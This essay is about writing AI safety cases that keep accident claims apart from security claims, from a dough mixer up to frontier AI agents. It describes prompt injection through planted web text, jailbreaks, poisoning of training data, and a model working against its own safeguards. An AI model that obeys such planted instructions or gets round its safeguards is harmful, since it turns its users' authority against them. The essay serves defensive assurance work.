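# Separating accident-safety claims from security claims in AI safety cases

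## Safety cases and the difference an attacker makes

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. A company that wants to run a nuclear plant, an offshore platform or a railway writes one, and a regulator examines it and decides whether to give permission. The British Ministry of Defence, whose definition many later writers borrow, says the case should be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". The usual British test requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable" rather than zero, which means that the owner keeps paying for improvements until the next one would cost grossly more than it gains. A safety case covers only the setting it names, so a case for driving a vehicle on roads doesn't show that the vehicle is safe on rough ground.

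*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the first formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. After a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, regulations in 1992 required offshore oil and gas operators to produce a safety case. Similar regulations for the railways followed in 1994. In defence, the practice went furthest with aircraft, and by 2014 about three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case drawn in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way of diagramming these arguments. Carmakers, hospitals and the owners of tall buildings have since adopted the method.

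Safety engineers like the method because it can be adapted to each plant. A prescriptive rule tells the builder to fit a guard of a certain height. Under a safety case regime, the regulator sets a goal and the operator has to show that the plant meets it, using whatever argument suits the plant. The operator therefore also decides, within limits, what the argument covers. If the list of hazards (states of the system that can lead to harm) leaves out sabotage, the case can be thorough and honest without addressing it. This omission is often deliberate. Feakins and colleagues point out that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate domains. That separation is tolerable as long as readers know which kind of case they are reading.

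### Claims, arguments, evidence and assumptions

Picture a large dough mixer in a bakery, with an emergency stop button on the front. A very small safety case for it, with invented figures, might look like this:

- Claim: the mixer will not seriously injure anyone during ordinary baking.
  - Argument: the dangerous moment comes when the turning hook catches an arm. A worker then hits the stop button, the power goes off, and the hook halts before it can break a bone.
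    - Claim: the hook halts within a quarter turn.
      - Evidence: 500 test stops with a full bowl, all within a quarter turn.
    - Claim: the power fails to go off at most once in a million presses of the button.
      - Argument: two switches cut the power, and either one is enough.
      - Evidence: test records in which each switch sticks about once in a thousand presses.
  - Assumptions: the two switches fail independently of each other; the wiring stays as the engineers left it; nobody near the mixer wants it to keep turning.

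A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false. Evidence is a record, such as a test result or a maintenance log. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, and writers are most tempted to skip it. Five hundred test stops, for example, are only measurements until someone explains why a quarter turn is too little to break an arm. A reviewer looking for faults will usually have more success with the argument than with the test data.

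Assumptions are whatever the writer takes as given. Goal Structuring Notation has a symbol for them, but a writer can draw only the ones that come to mind, and a real safety case for a mixer would probably omit the last assumption on the list. It is a benign assumption, meaning an assumption, stated or not, that nobody seeking harm chooses the faults and inputs. This is usually true, and bakers, for example, rarely want to injure each other.

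### What changes when someone wants the machine to fail

The figure of one in a million comes from multiplying 1/1,000 by 1/1,000, and the multiplication is legitimate only if the two switches fail independently. The general rule is

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed).

Engineers already set the second factor higher than the simple calculation does, because damp in the control cabinet or a bad batch of parts can disable both switches together. With a saboteur, the second factor is close to 1, because anyone who disables one switch and knows there are two will disable the other too. The first factor is no longer a failure rate, because it depends on whether anyone wants to disable the switches and can get at the cabinet, neither of which can be learned from bench tests of the switches.

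A stuck switch does harm only if someone's arm is in the bowl at the time, which rarely happens by chance. An attacker (someone who chooses actions to defeat the system or its safeguards) can also choose the timing, by waiting until an arm is in the bowl.

The best-known name for this difference comes from *Programming Satan's Computer*, a mid-1990s paper by Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, and his colleague Roger Needham. The paper is about cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages by which computers identify each other and approve transactions. People routinely got these protocols wrong, even though a protocol may have only two to five messages. Anderson and Needham blamed the difficulty on a hostile opponent who can alter messages at will, so that the programmer faces a machine whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible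 moment". They called that machine Satan's computer and contrasted it with the more common problem of programming Murphy's computer, named after the law that whatever can go wrong will. People now tend to describe the contrast as one between Murphy's law and Satan's law instead.

In *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2001) credited the phrase to Anderson's paper with Needham and contrasted it with Murphy's computer, on which a program has to work despite random errors and mistakes. In a newsletter, Schneier (2003) gave the example of an airport X-ray machine that finds the knives people forgot to take out of their bags but may still miss a knife that somebody chose and packed to get past it.

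The original paper is persuasive because of the failures it collects. Denning and Sacco published a three-message protocol in 1982, and Martín Abadi noticed only in 1994 that the person who received a message could then pose as its sender. The protocol was sound between honest parties, so any number of trial runs with honest users would have succeeded and counted as evidence in its favour. Needham's own 1978 protocol had a similar history, with one weakness already known and another only just discovered when the paper appeared.

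Attackers also tend not to target the parts of a system that its designers worked on most. Anderson and Needham cite surveys of banking systems and utility meters in which the great majority of real security failures came from opportunistic use of blunders in design and management, while direct attacks on the encryption were rare. The makers of one prepayment electricity meter had protected the amount of credit on the customer's token but not the tariff, so a token with a false tariff could keep a meter running almost forever. Somebody had presumably satisfied themselves that nobody could forge credit, and they may well have been right, but their argument did not cover the tariff.

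These cases of fraud and impersonation were selected because they went wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often careful designs fail. They do show that a design's ability to withstand accidents is little evidence that it will withstand an attacker. Anderson and Needham hoped that lessons from Satan's computer would help with Murphy's, which is reasonable because a design that survives an attacker has often dealt with accidents too. This isn't always true, since a locked cabinet that keeps out a saboteur also keeps out a baker who urgently needs the isolator switch inside.

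### A true claim in the wrong hands

Suppose the bakery's owner connects the mixer to the company network so that the manufacturer can adjust it remotely. An insurer asks whether an intruder could use the connection to hurt the staff. The manager sends the safety case and points to the line about one failure in a million presses, and the insurer is satisfied.

The figure was correct when the engineers wrote it, and it is still correct for switches that wear out. But the engineers made an accident claim, a claim that harm is unlikely when nobody is trying to cause it. The insurer needed a security claim, a claim that harm is unlikely even when a stated attacker tries to cause it, and mistook the engineers' claim for one. The network connection made this mistake more serious but did not create it, since the claim had never covered deliberate harm, such as an employee with a grudge tampering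 with the switches by hand.

Another ten thousand test stops would strengthen the engineers' accident claim but would not help answer the insurer's question. To answer it, somebody has to specify who the intruder might be and what that person can reach, and then look for ways in that the original argument does not cover. It is easy to mistake the accident claim for a security claim because the sentence in the safety case, "The power fails to go off at most once in a million presses", does not include the conditions under which it is true.

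### Safety cases for frontier AI

In 2024, researchers began to propose safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Clymer and colleagues described a safety case as a rationale that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular deployment, and noted that six British industries used the method. Buhl and colleagues gave a similar definition and cited the use of safety cases in nuclear power, aviation and autonomous vehicles. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also made safety cases a research agenda in 2024. Its researchers then drafted partial examples, including an argument that a model lacks the ability to help with serious cyberattacks. Anthropic and Google DeepMind added safety cases to their safety frameworks, the published rules they use to assess and limit severe risks from their models.

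Neither of the two 2024 definitions mentions an attacker. This omission is mostly harmless for a dough mixer, but some users of a public chatbot are trying to get dangerous help from it. The chatbot's setting therefore includes attackers, even if the writer of the safety case has not considered them.

By late 2026, safety cases had considerable support but no settled form. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continued. It described safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard. By November, OpenAI required models and their safeguards to pass a safety review before moving from research to staff use and from there to the public, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model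 safeguards after security incident*. An internal review is a weaker check than a regulator who can refuse a licence. Feakins and colleagues also found in March 2026 that frontier AI lacked the established standards that engineers in other industries use to derive detailed safety requirements.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, mainly object that AI developers and the researchers around them have adopted the name of the safety case without much of the practice. This complaint goes deeper than missing standards. They argue that the reason to use safety cases for AI at all is that they have worked in dangerous industries. That record doesn't support using them for AI if the techniques that worked in those industries are left out.

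Feakins and colleagues find that AI safety cases most lack work across the whole life of a system. A conventional safety case begins with the first design decisions and continues until the owner scraps the plant. The AI versions mostly justify only the decision to deploy, after training is over, and they rely on tests that found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft, which are safe to fly because of engineering choices made throughout development, with crash-free test flights only part of the evidence. They also find missing arguments. One published example claims that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattack and cites evidence directly, without explaining how the evidence supports the claim. Finally, they question counting only catastrophes. Clymer and colleagues set the threshold at billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, which leaves it unclear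 whether a model trained towards a wrongly specified goal is a hazard before the damage gets that large.

Some of this criticism can be answered. The York paper acknowledges that Buhl and colleagues briefly discuss steps across a system's life, and that later work by Hilton and colleagues covers decisions made during development. It also considers the defence that frontier AI is too new for the old methods, and replies that the old lessons still apply. OpenAI's September guidelines meet part of the complaint by moving the safety argument earlier, into training, whether or not they were meant as a response.

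Other critics would give up more of the method. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that safety cases badly affect how developers think, and that developers would do better to concentrate on gathering evidence. Bowen and colleagues worry that a developer need only produce one compelling case and can then stop testing. Feakins and colleagues answer that this misreads the tradition, in which evaluation continues after release and engineers have complained for years about safety cases that go unused once written. That is a fair defence of the method as its best practitioners use it, but it offers less reassurance about how a developer in a hurry will use it.

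The older tradition, however, offers less help with attackers than the York paper might suggest. The paper recognizes the boundary between safety and security, and objects to one proposal for a "national security safety case" partly because the two kinds of argument developed separately. Yet one of the two dangers in its own worked example is a model that can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and that danger comes largely from a person who wants the weapon. The paper outlines a remedy in layers. Developers cannot remove every relevant text from the training data, so they train the model on human feedback to refuse. Because that training is imperfect, they add a method that has the model reason about its safety rules before it answers, and somebody in authority decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The paper mentions jailbreaks, inputs that get a model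 to give help its safeguards should refuse, as a risk that remains after the feedback training. But the outline does not specify who is asking or how long that person will keep trying. Without that information, nobody can tell whether the second layer catches what the first one missed or fails on the same request, which is also the problem with the mixer's two switches.

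## Sorting claims by who or what causes the harm

A reviewer can find out whether a claim covers attackers by writing down the chain of events that it rules out, from the first event to the injury or loss, with every person who plays a part. Three questions then decide the label:

1. What starts the chain? It could be a worn part, a storm, a typing error, a flaw in the design, or somebody who wants the harm to happen.
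2. Does anyone in the chain choose actions in order to defeat the system or its safeguards?
3. If nobody does, would the claim still hold if somebody did?

A claim is a security claim if the chain of events leading to harm requires someone who is trying to defeat the system. It is an accident claim if the chain requires no such person and the claim would fail against one. A claim that holds in both cases is labeled "both", and its writer has to name the attacker and give evidence for both the accident and the security parts. If nobody knows whether a claim would hold against an attacker, it should be labeled "accident", because readers use the label to decide what they can rely on.

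Even for the bakery's mixer, it takes some thought to tell whether a claim would hold against an intruder. The claim that the hook halts within a quarter turn is an accident claim, because an intruder who used the manufacturer's remote connection to raise the motor's speed might make the hook travel further than it did in any of the test stops. This is easy to miss because nobody can use a network to change how dough drags on a hook. The claim that the hook can't turn while the mixer is unplugged does hold against that intruder and deserves the label "both", though it holds only against people who can't get to the socket.

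Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind use a similar test in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, sorting severe risks from AI by features such as "which actor, if any, has bad intent". The risk is misuse when the user is the adversary, misalignment when the AI system is, and a mistake when there is no adversary. Structural risks arise among many people and systems, with no single one at fault. Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to work well on mistakes because nobody is working against it. They warn that their groups overlap and leave some risks out. Because they define misuse as something the user does, a stranger who plants instructions in a web page fits none of the groups neatly, which matters when labelling claims. Asking whether anyone in the chain is an adversary covers both this stranger and a model that works against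 its own safeguards.

### What different writers mean by safety

The label is "accident" rather than "safety" because specialists disagree about what "safety" covers, and a reader may assume any of their definitions.

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish safety from security by intent. They define AI safety as a system's ability to avoid unintended harmful outcomes, and AI security as its resilience to intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. They want a sharp distinction because the two problems need different tools, much as a checksum detects a message garbled by noise but not one altered by a forger. Their definitions make it easier to choose methods and specialists, and are the closest of the four approaches here to the accident and security labels.

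This distinction works less well for misuse. If a criminal simply asks a chatbot for help with a fraud and gets it, the harm is intended, but the criminal hasn't attacked the chatbot's data, algorithms or operations. Lin and colleagues sensibly place deliberate misuse under security, but their definition doesn't quite cover it. They also list content filters and training on human feedback as safety mechanisms, and jailbreaks as security threats. A company that divided its work this way could make one team responsible for the filter and another for attacks on it.

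The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines safety broadly. In its glossary, a safe AI system is one that is unlikely to cause harm, "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions". It defines security more narrowly, as resilience to technical interference such as cyberattacks or leaks of source code. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) also makes safety the umbrella term, covering harm "whether accidental or adversarial". This usage suits a government that wants one word for all the harm AI might do to its citizens, including harm from deliberate misuse.

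As a result, readers can no longer tell from the word "safe" which causes of harm the writer examined. A reader who goes by this glossary will expect every safety case to cover malicious misuse, but an engineer trained on machinery may never have thought to include it. Test names cause similar confusion. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) counts planted instructions among the safety risks for agents, so a good "safety" score may or may not include performance under attack.

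*Security-Informed Safety* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud, 2013) defines safety as protecting the environment from the system, and security as protecting the system from the environment. An engineer can apply these definitions without guessing at anyone's motives. They also make it easy to see how an intruder at a chemical plant can cause an accident by harming the plant's controls, so that the plant then harms its neighbours. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend splitting the claim "System is safe and secure" into issues that concern only security, only safety, or both. They add that the hazards stay the same when an attacker appears, but judgements about how likely each one is to cause an accident may change. The mixer's hazard, for example, is still a turning hook with an arm in the bowl.

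However, the direction of harm does not reliably show whether anyone intended it. Read literally, the definition makes a lightning strike on a control cabinet a security matter and a poisoner taking advice from a chatbot a safety matter. Bloomfield and colleagues offer the definition only "broadly speaking", and when they revise a safety case they add a description of the attackers, which the definition alone does not require.

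Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, care less about which definition people adopt than about whether risk managers cover both safety and security. They want risk managers to keep the two ways of thinking distinct while managing them together. People who work on accidents can often estimate probabilities from past data. Those estimates fail against an attacker, as they did for the mixer's two switches, so people who work on attacks have to consider the worst case.

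Medical devices are Qi and colleagues' best example of how security can be overlooked when nobody names it. American manufacturers already had to manage safety risks, but the Food and Drug Administration still had to issue guidance in 2014 to make sure they considered cybersecurity, and legislation followed in 2022. Qi and colleagues also searched Meta's 2023 technical report on Llama 2 and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times. This is weaker evidence, because a developer can discuss attacks under the heading of safety.

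Joint management also exposes conflicts between safety and security. Training a model to withstand attacks can make it less accurate for ordinary users, and a team that measures only one of these effects won't notice the trade-off. But joint management can obscure who is responsible for which evidence. In *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security*, Johnson and Kelly (2019) propose keeping the two kinds of work separate and having the teams exchange information at planned points. They observe that no unified method had been widely adopted, and that security teams are often so small that their engineers may be unable to attend all the meetings a merged process requires. Safety engineers also tend to assume a benevolent operator, while security engineers assume an intelligent attacker, and a merged document can contain both assumptions. Qi and colleagues don't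 prescribe how to organise the teams, so a company could follow both papers.

The choice of words can affect which questions reviewers ask. In Chinese, one word, *anquan*, means both safety and security. Zhao (2026), in *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, imagines a safety case for a self-driving car which claims that the system has a mitigation for every hazardous scenario the engineers identified. An attacker then gets past the check on software updates and changes how the car perceives its surroundings. Zhao expects that reviewers who see only an "*anquan* problem" may ask whether the hazard analysis was thorough, but never ask for a threat model or for evidence about the update check. English speakers can make the same mistake with the word "safe". The British government considered the difference important enough to rename its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

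Safety case writers can label a claim "accident" without settling whether safety includes protection against malice, because the label means the same thing under either definition.

### Borderline cases

Engineers and AI researchers apply the word "misuse" to different people. Shah and colleagues use it for users who intend to cause harm. In the engineering tradition that Zhao describes, safety covers intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is mostly carelessness, such as a driver relying on lane-keeping software on a road it can't handle. ISO 21448, a standard for driver assistance and automated driving, covers such misuse even when nothing in the car has failed. This driver isn't trying to defeat anything, so a claim about the driver is an accident claim. So is a claim about a patient who follows a chatbot's mistaken medical advice, which Lin and colleagues also classify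 as a safety case.

There is no sharp line between careless and mischievous use. Qi and colleagues describe a grey area in which casual users give an AI system adversarial inputs out of curiosity or for amusement, and they cite the failure of Microsoft's chatbot Tay as an example. A claim that has to hold against these users is a security claim, because the label depends more on the user's method than on the motive. Someone who tries one input after another until a safeguard gives way is choosing inputs to defeat it, even as a joke, and tests on ordinary requests are a poor guide to what that person will find.

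A customer may deliberately switch off a safeguard because it slows the work down, without wanting anyone to get hurt. A French paper, *Sécurité des systèmes critiques et cybercriminalité* (2010), groups intentional human faults without intent to harm with accidental ones, and separates both from faults with intent to harm. That grouping is right for a claim about what happens once the safeguard is off. Some customers will use any off switch they find, so an accident claim that assumes the safeguard is running doesn't cover them. A claim that customers can't switch the safeguard off is a security claim, whatever their motive, because a customer who finds the switch locked may look for a way around the lock and can be as inventive as a malicious attacker.

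An attacker who poisons training data may finish months before anyone is harmed. The attacker plants false records, a developer trains a model on them in good faith, and a doctor later gets a wrong diagnosis from it. Neither the developer nor the doctor means any harm, so the reviewer has to trace the error back to its origin. Lin and colleagues treat it as a safety issue when a model misreads an X-ray because of a flaw in the image, and as a security issue when an attacker has poisoned the training data to skew the model's diagnoses. The patient can't tell which has happened, and a test of average accuracy may not reveal it either. Qi and colleagues note that poisoning can produce errors on specific examples, and a model with such a defect might do well on all the others. A claim about accuracy on ordinary images is an accident claim, and it lends almost no support to the security claim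 that nobody has tampered with the data.

Hostile instructions in a web page, an attack researchers call indirect prompt injection, are harder to classify because the user is honest and the page may look ordinary. According to *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), a web agent takes in the user's request and the page's text together and cannot reliably treat the request as an instruction and the page as data. The attacker needs no access to the user's conversation. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), placing text where the agent will read it is enough. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) calls the underlying weakness the "confused deputy", an older computer security term for a program that has real authority and can end up using it for the wrong person.

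When an assistant obeys malicious instructions hidden in a website, the result looks like a mistake to the user. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, also groups this case with mistakes, listing it under "misaligned goals" with an assistant that deletes every file when the user says "clean up my desktop". The grouping is reasonable in a document about model behaviour, since in both cases OpenAI wants the model to attend carefully to whose instructions it should follow. But it would mislead in a safety case. Testing the assistant on a thousand ordinary clean-up requests gives good evidence about whether it will wrongly delete files, but almost none about whether it will obey a malicious website, because the website's owner can rewrite the page until an attack succeeds.

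The hidden text alone doesn't determine the label either. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) says that the same sentence in a document can be an attack or a legitimate command, depending on whether the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) treats an instruction in outside data as necessary but not sufficient for this kind of attack. A page that tells staff to forward a form to their whole department might also lead an agent to forward it, even though no attacker is involved. So a claim that the agent follows only the instructions its user has authorised should be labelled "both", while a claim about text that somebody planted is a security claim.

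### Eight claims about one agent

Some developers already separate these causes. OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, which covers an agent that browses the web, distinguishes harmful requests from the user, the model's own mistakes, and malicious instructions on other people's websites. The card also describes the user, the model and the website as potentially "misaligned" actors. Dentosal, a LessWrong user, questioned using that word for a mistake. The objection is fair because the word makes an accident sound like an attack.

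OpenAI's *o3 CUA System Card*, which covers a later version of the agent, has separate sections for harmful requests and for mistakes. That version scored 1.0 for refusals in all three categories of harmful task, while its predecessor had scored 0.97 in two of them. These scores support a security claim about users who make the kinds of request in the test, but they don't measure how often the agent makes mistakes such as clicking the wrong button.

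The table applies the three questions to an invented product, an office agent that reads employees' email, browses the web, books travel and pays suppliers.

| Claim | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| On ordinary booking tasks, the agent picks the wrong date at most once in 500 bookings. | Accident | The model's own mistake starts the chain. A dishonest travel site could design its calendar to cause that mistake far more often. |
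| The agent refuses when an employee asks it to forge a receipt. | Security | The employee wants the fraud and can reword the request after a refusal. |
| If the connection to the bank drops during a payment, the agent does not pay twice. | Accident | A network fault starts the chain. The claim might well fail against a supplier who could fake the fault and collect the second payment. |
| Text that an outsider plants in a web page or email cannot make the agent send company files to that outsider. | Security | The chain needs somebody to plant the text, even though the employee using the agent is honest. |
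| The agent asks the employee to confirm any payment above £200, whatever prompted the payment. | Both | The check has to catch the agent's misreadings as well as planted instructions. The claim could stay true while an outsider took the money in payments of £199, so the security half needs a further claim about totals. |
| When a customer turns off confirmations to save time, the agent still stops at its daily spending limit. | Accident | The customer means no harm and leaves the limit alone. A thief with the customer's password might raise the limit before spending anything. |
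| Nobody has planted records in the training data to make the agent favour a particular supplier. | Security | Only a deliberate act could make this false. Honest errors in the data need an accident claim of their own. |
| An administrator can stop the agent within ten seconds, whether it has malfunctioned or an intruder has taken control of it. | Both | Timed trials support the claim for malfunctions. For intruders, somebody has to try to disable the stop control before the administrator reaches it. |

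## Writing the threat-model statement

Nobody can check a security claim without knowing which attacker it is about. The office agent's maker might claim that text planted by an outsider can't make the agent send out company files, thinking of someone who tries a few well-known tricks. A customer may take the claim to cover a rival who works on the attack for a month. A threat model states which attackers the writer considered, with their aims, access, knowledge and resources, and which the writer left out.

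Carmakers face the same problem under ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, which calls for a security assurance case, the security counterpart of a safety case. Mohamad (2023), in *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains*, points out that people can interpret "acceptably secure" differently and that companies may have their own internal definitions. The case therefore has to include the level of security it is meant to show.

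### What to put in it

A usable statement has nine entries:

- Actor: how the attacker is related to the system, for example as a customer, a supplier or a stranger. Readers can then notice that a likely attacker is missing before anyone pays for tests.
- Aim: what the attacker wants. A thief who wants files will try to avoid notice, but a vandal who wants to stop the agent working may not care, so an alarm that deters one may not deter the other.
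- Access: what the attacker can reach at the start. Anybody can send the office agent an email, but only staff can open its settings page.
- Knowledge: what the attacker knows about the design. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, treat the design as public unless there is evidence that the attacker needs controlled information that nobody could recover from a bought unit.
- Money and time, including the number of people and their skills. The maker needs these figures to hire a test team that resembles the attacker.
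- Number of attempts: a safeguard that stops 999 attempts in 1,000 works well against someone who gets one try, and badly against someone who can automate ten thousand.
- Insiders: whether employees and contractors count as attackers. They start with access that an outsider has to work for, so evidence about outsiders rarely covers them.
- Exclusions: which attackers and methods the claim leaves out, and who deals with them instead. Otherwise readers can't tell whether the writer considered an attacker and set it aside or never thought of it.
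- Lapse: the date or event after which the statement no longer supports the claim. Breier and Hou reopen a decision when, for example, the design changes or somebody publishes an attack on a similar component. A date is useful as well, because nobody may notice the event.

### Where it sits in a safety case

Goal Structuring Notation has separate symbols for context and assumptions, and a threat model needs both. The description of the attacker is context because it defines what the claim is about. For example, "The outsider can send up to 5,000 emails" can't be wrong, because the writer is choosing which outsider the claim covers. "The mail filter stops any outsider after 5,000 emails" is an assumption that could be false, so somebody has to check it.

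Each entry should be attached to a named claim, because claims about the same product can involve different attackers. For example, a general statement at the front of the safety case that employees are trusted would suit the office agent's claim about planted text, but it would leave the claim about forged receipts without an attacker, because the attacker there is an employee.

Attaching the entries to claims also shows the limits of a broader claim. Suppose the claim that the agent doesn't leak files depends on two narrower claims, one tested against an outsider with a month and the other against an outsider with a day. The broader claim then holds only against the outsider with a day.

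### Borrowing a ready-made scale

A writer can save work by citing a published scale. The industrial standard IEC 62443 defines security levels, ISO/SAE 21434 rates attack feasibility, and the research organisation RAND classifies the attackers AI developers may face. These scales measure different things, and none covers all nine entries.

IEC 62443 is a series of standards for the security of industrial control systems. Its Level 1 covers casual or accidental violations. Level 2 covers deliberate violations by people with simple means, few resources, general skills and low motivation. Level 3 covers attackers with sophisticated means, moderate resources and knowledge of industrial systems. Level 4 covers attackers with extensive resources and high motivation.

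Level 1 therefore involves no attacker. ISA's *Commercial Off-the-Shelf Components Need Elevated Cybersecurity Protection* (2024) confirms that Level 1 capabilities are not meant to protect against deliberate violations. ISA, the professional society that began the series, urges makers of off-the-shelf components to reach at least Level 2. Its certification programme, ISASecure, has reported that a third of its certifications were at Level 2 or 3. A buyer is unlikely to guess that a Level 1 cybersecurity certificate supports only an accident claim.

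Engineers work out a component's security level from its features. In Microchip's *How to Comply to ISA/IEC 62443-4-2*, a component that meets the basic requirement for password strength reaches Level 2 on passwords. Rules on how human users create and renew passwords raise it to Level 3, and renewal rules for all users raise it to Level 4. The engineer repeats this for each group of requirements, and the lowest result is the component's level. This is a good way to find out which protections are present, but it is weak evidence of how long they would withstand an attack, because it doesn't require anyone to attack the component.

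A single number can also hide variation within a product. Analog Devices' *IEC 62443 Series of Cyber Security Standards* explains that a level can be written as seven numbers, one for each family of requirements. It suggests that Level 1 may be enough for confidentiality, restricted data flow and availability if the only concern is functional safety, the part of safety that depends on protective functions working when components fail. This is plausible for confidentiality, since reading a temperature doesn't change it. It is less convincing for data flow, because the safety controller may depend on barriers between networks to keep intruders out. A statement that cites a level should give all seven numbers and add figures for time, money and attempts, because the scale has none and "moderate resources" is vague.

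Under ISO/SAE 21434, engineers rate an attack rather than an attacker. The standard doesn't prescribe a method, but in the most detailed of its three examples they add up points for what the attack requires:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
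| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke items 9 |

A total of up to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. A high rating is worse for the defender, because it means the attack is easy. Different kinds of attack can have the same total. A layman who needs six months and nothing else scores 17, and so does an expert who needs a day, confidential documents and a moderate window of opportunity. Both attacks rate as medium, but locking up the documents would stop only the expert.

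An attack's feasibility rating depends heavily on what the engineers assume about the attacker. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (2026) compares two versions of an attack that could do the same damage. One takes an expert with confidential design data up to a month and scores 21 points, or low feasibility. The other takes a merely proficient attacker with no inside knowledge a week and scores 8 points, or high feasibility.

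Breier and Hou found an even wider range for a single hardware attack on the check a car's computer makes before it starts or updates its software. Feasibility is very low (27 points) for the first person to work out the attack, using their own unit. Once the attack is published, feasibility is high (11) for a follower with their own unit, medium (15) for one in a repair workshop, and low (21) for a stranger who has to remove and return the part unnoticed. The standard's two other example methods give a very low rating to every attack that needs physical access, however badly the maker has protected the part. A feasibility rating is therefore of little use in a threat model unless the writer states which attacker it applies to. The rating also doesn't cover the attacker's aim or whether anyone is likely to try.

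RAND's scale comes closest to a complete description of an attacker. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) considered how to prevent theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model can do. It defined five classes of operation, OC1 to OC5 (for "operational capacity"), each roughly equivalent to the following:

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
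|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure or access |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | $10,000 | Own infrastructure, no access |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | $1 million | Major infrastructure but no access; the insider has significant access |
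| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources |
| OC5 | 1,000 people, years ahead of public expertise | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

Each class has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5. An SL3 system, for example, "can likely thwart" OC3 operations. RAND is more cautious about SL5 systems, which "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most OC5 operations. A developer who writes that its weights are safe from the most capable states is therefore claiming more than RAND claims for SL5.

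The levels cover only theft. RAND left out misuse of a model through its ordinary interface, so a developer could reach SL5 and still have a chatbot that an unskilled but persistent user can jailbreak. It also left insiders out of SL2, although it considers them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. OC3 groups insiders with criminal syndicates because defending against either costs about the same, so a developer that has prepared for only one of them has to make that clear. Most of RAND's analysis of state attackers assumes a foreign state working in secret, and a developer whose own government might want the weights has a harder problem.

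RAND's estimates of whether an attack is feasible are for a single operation. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

P(at least one success in n attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Twenty independent operations, each with a 5% chance of success, have a 64% chance of at least one success. Real attackers may do better than this if they learn from their failures, or worse if the same sound defence keeps stopping them.

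The same abbreviation can refer to different scales. RAND's SL1 is meant to stop amateurs, while Level 1 of IEC 62443, also written SL1, isn't meant to stop deliberate attacks. The level can also differ by asset. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies RAND's classes to the techniques and know-how behind AI models, and notes that a company might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its know-how. A claim such as "We are at SL4" therefore needs to specify the scale and what is being protected.

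### Naming actors or naming capabilities

"Criminal groups" is easier to understand than "ten skilled people, one month, remote access" because most readers have some idea of what criminals want. Thinking about particular people also helps a writer find attackers they would miss if they started from a budget. For a car, Breier and Hou list the owner, a workshop, a stranger with brief access, an analyst with a spare unit and a remote intruder. The owner is easy to overlook, but some owners would like to defeat the speed limiter or wind back the odometer. Writers also need to name actors to judge how likely an attack is, because a budget doesn't specify who would be motivated to carry it out.

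Naming an actor in a threat-model statement puts no limit on what the actor can do. *Commodification of Cyber Capabilities* (2019) describes a "grand cyber arms bazaar" in which advanced tools are widely available from commercial, criminal and open sources. Its middle category, "emerging actors", includes both nation states and criminal organisations. Documents also classify the same actor differently. Schneider Electric's *IEC 62443 Standard* matches cybercrime to Level 2 of that standard, while *OT Security Notes* (2026) puts organised crime at Level 3, so a plant owner who asks for protection against criminals could be sold either level. *OT Security Notes* puts disgruntled employees at Level 2, while RAND puts them in its OC3 category with criminal syndicates.

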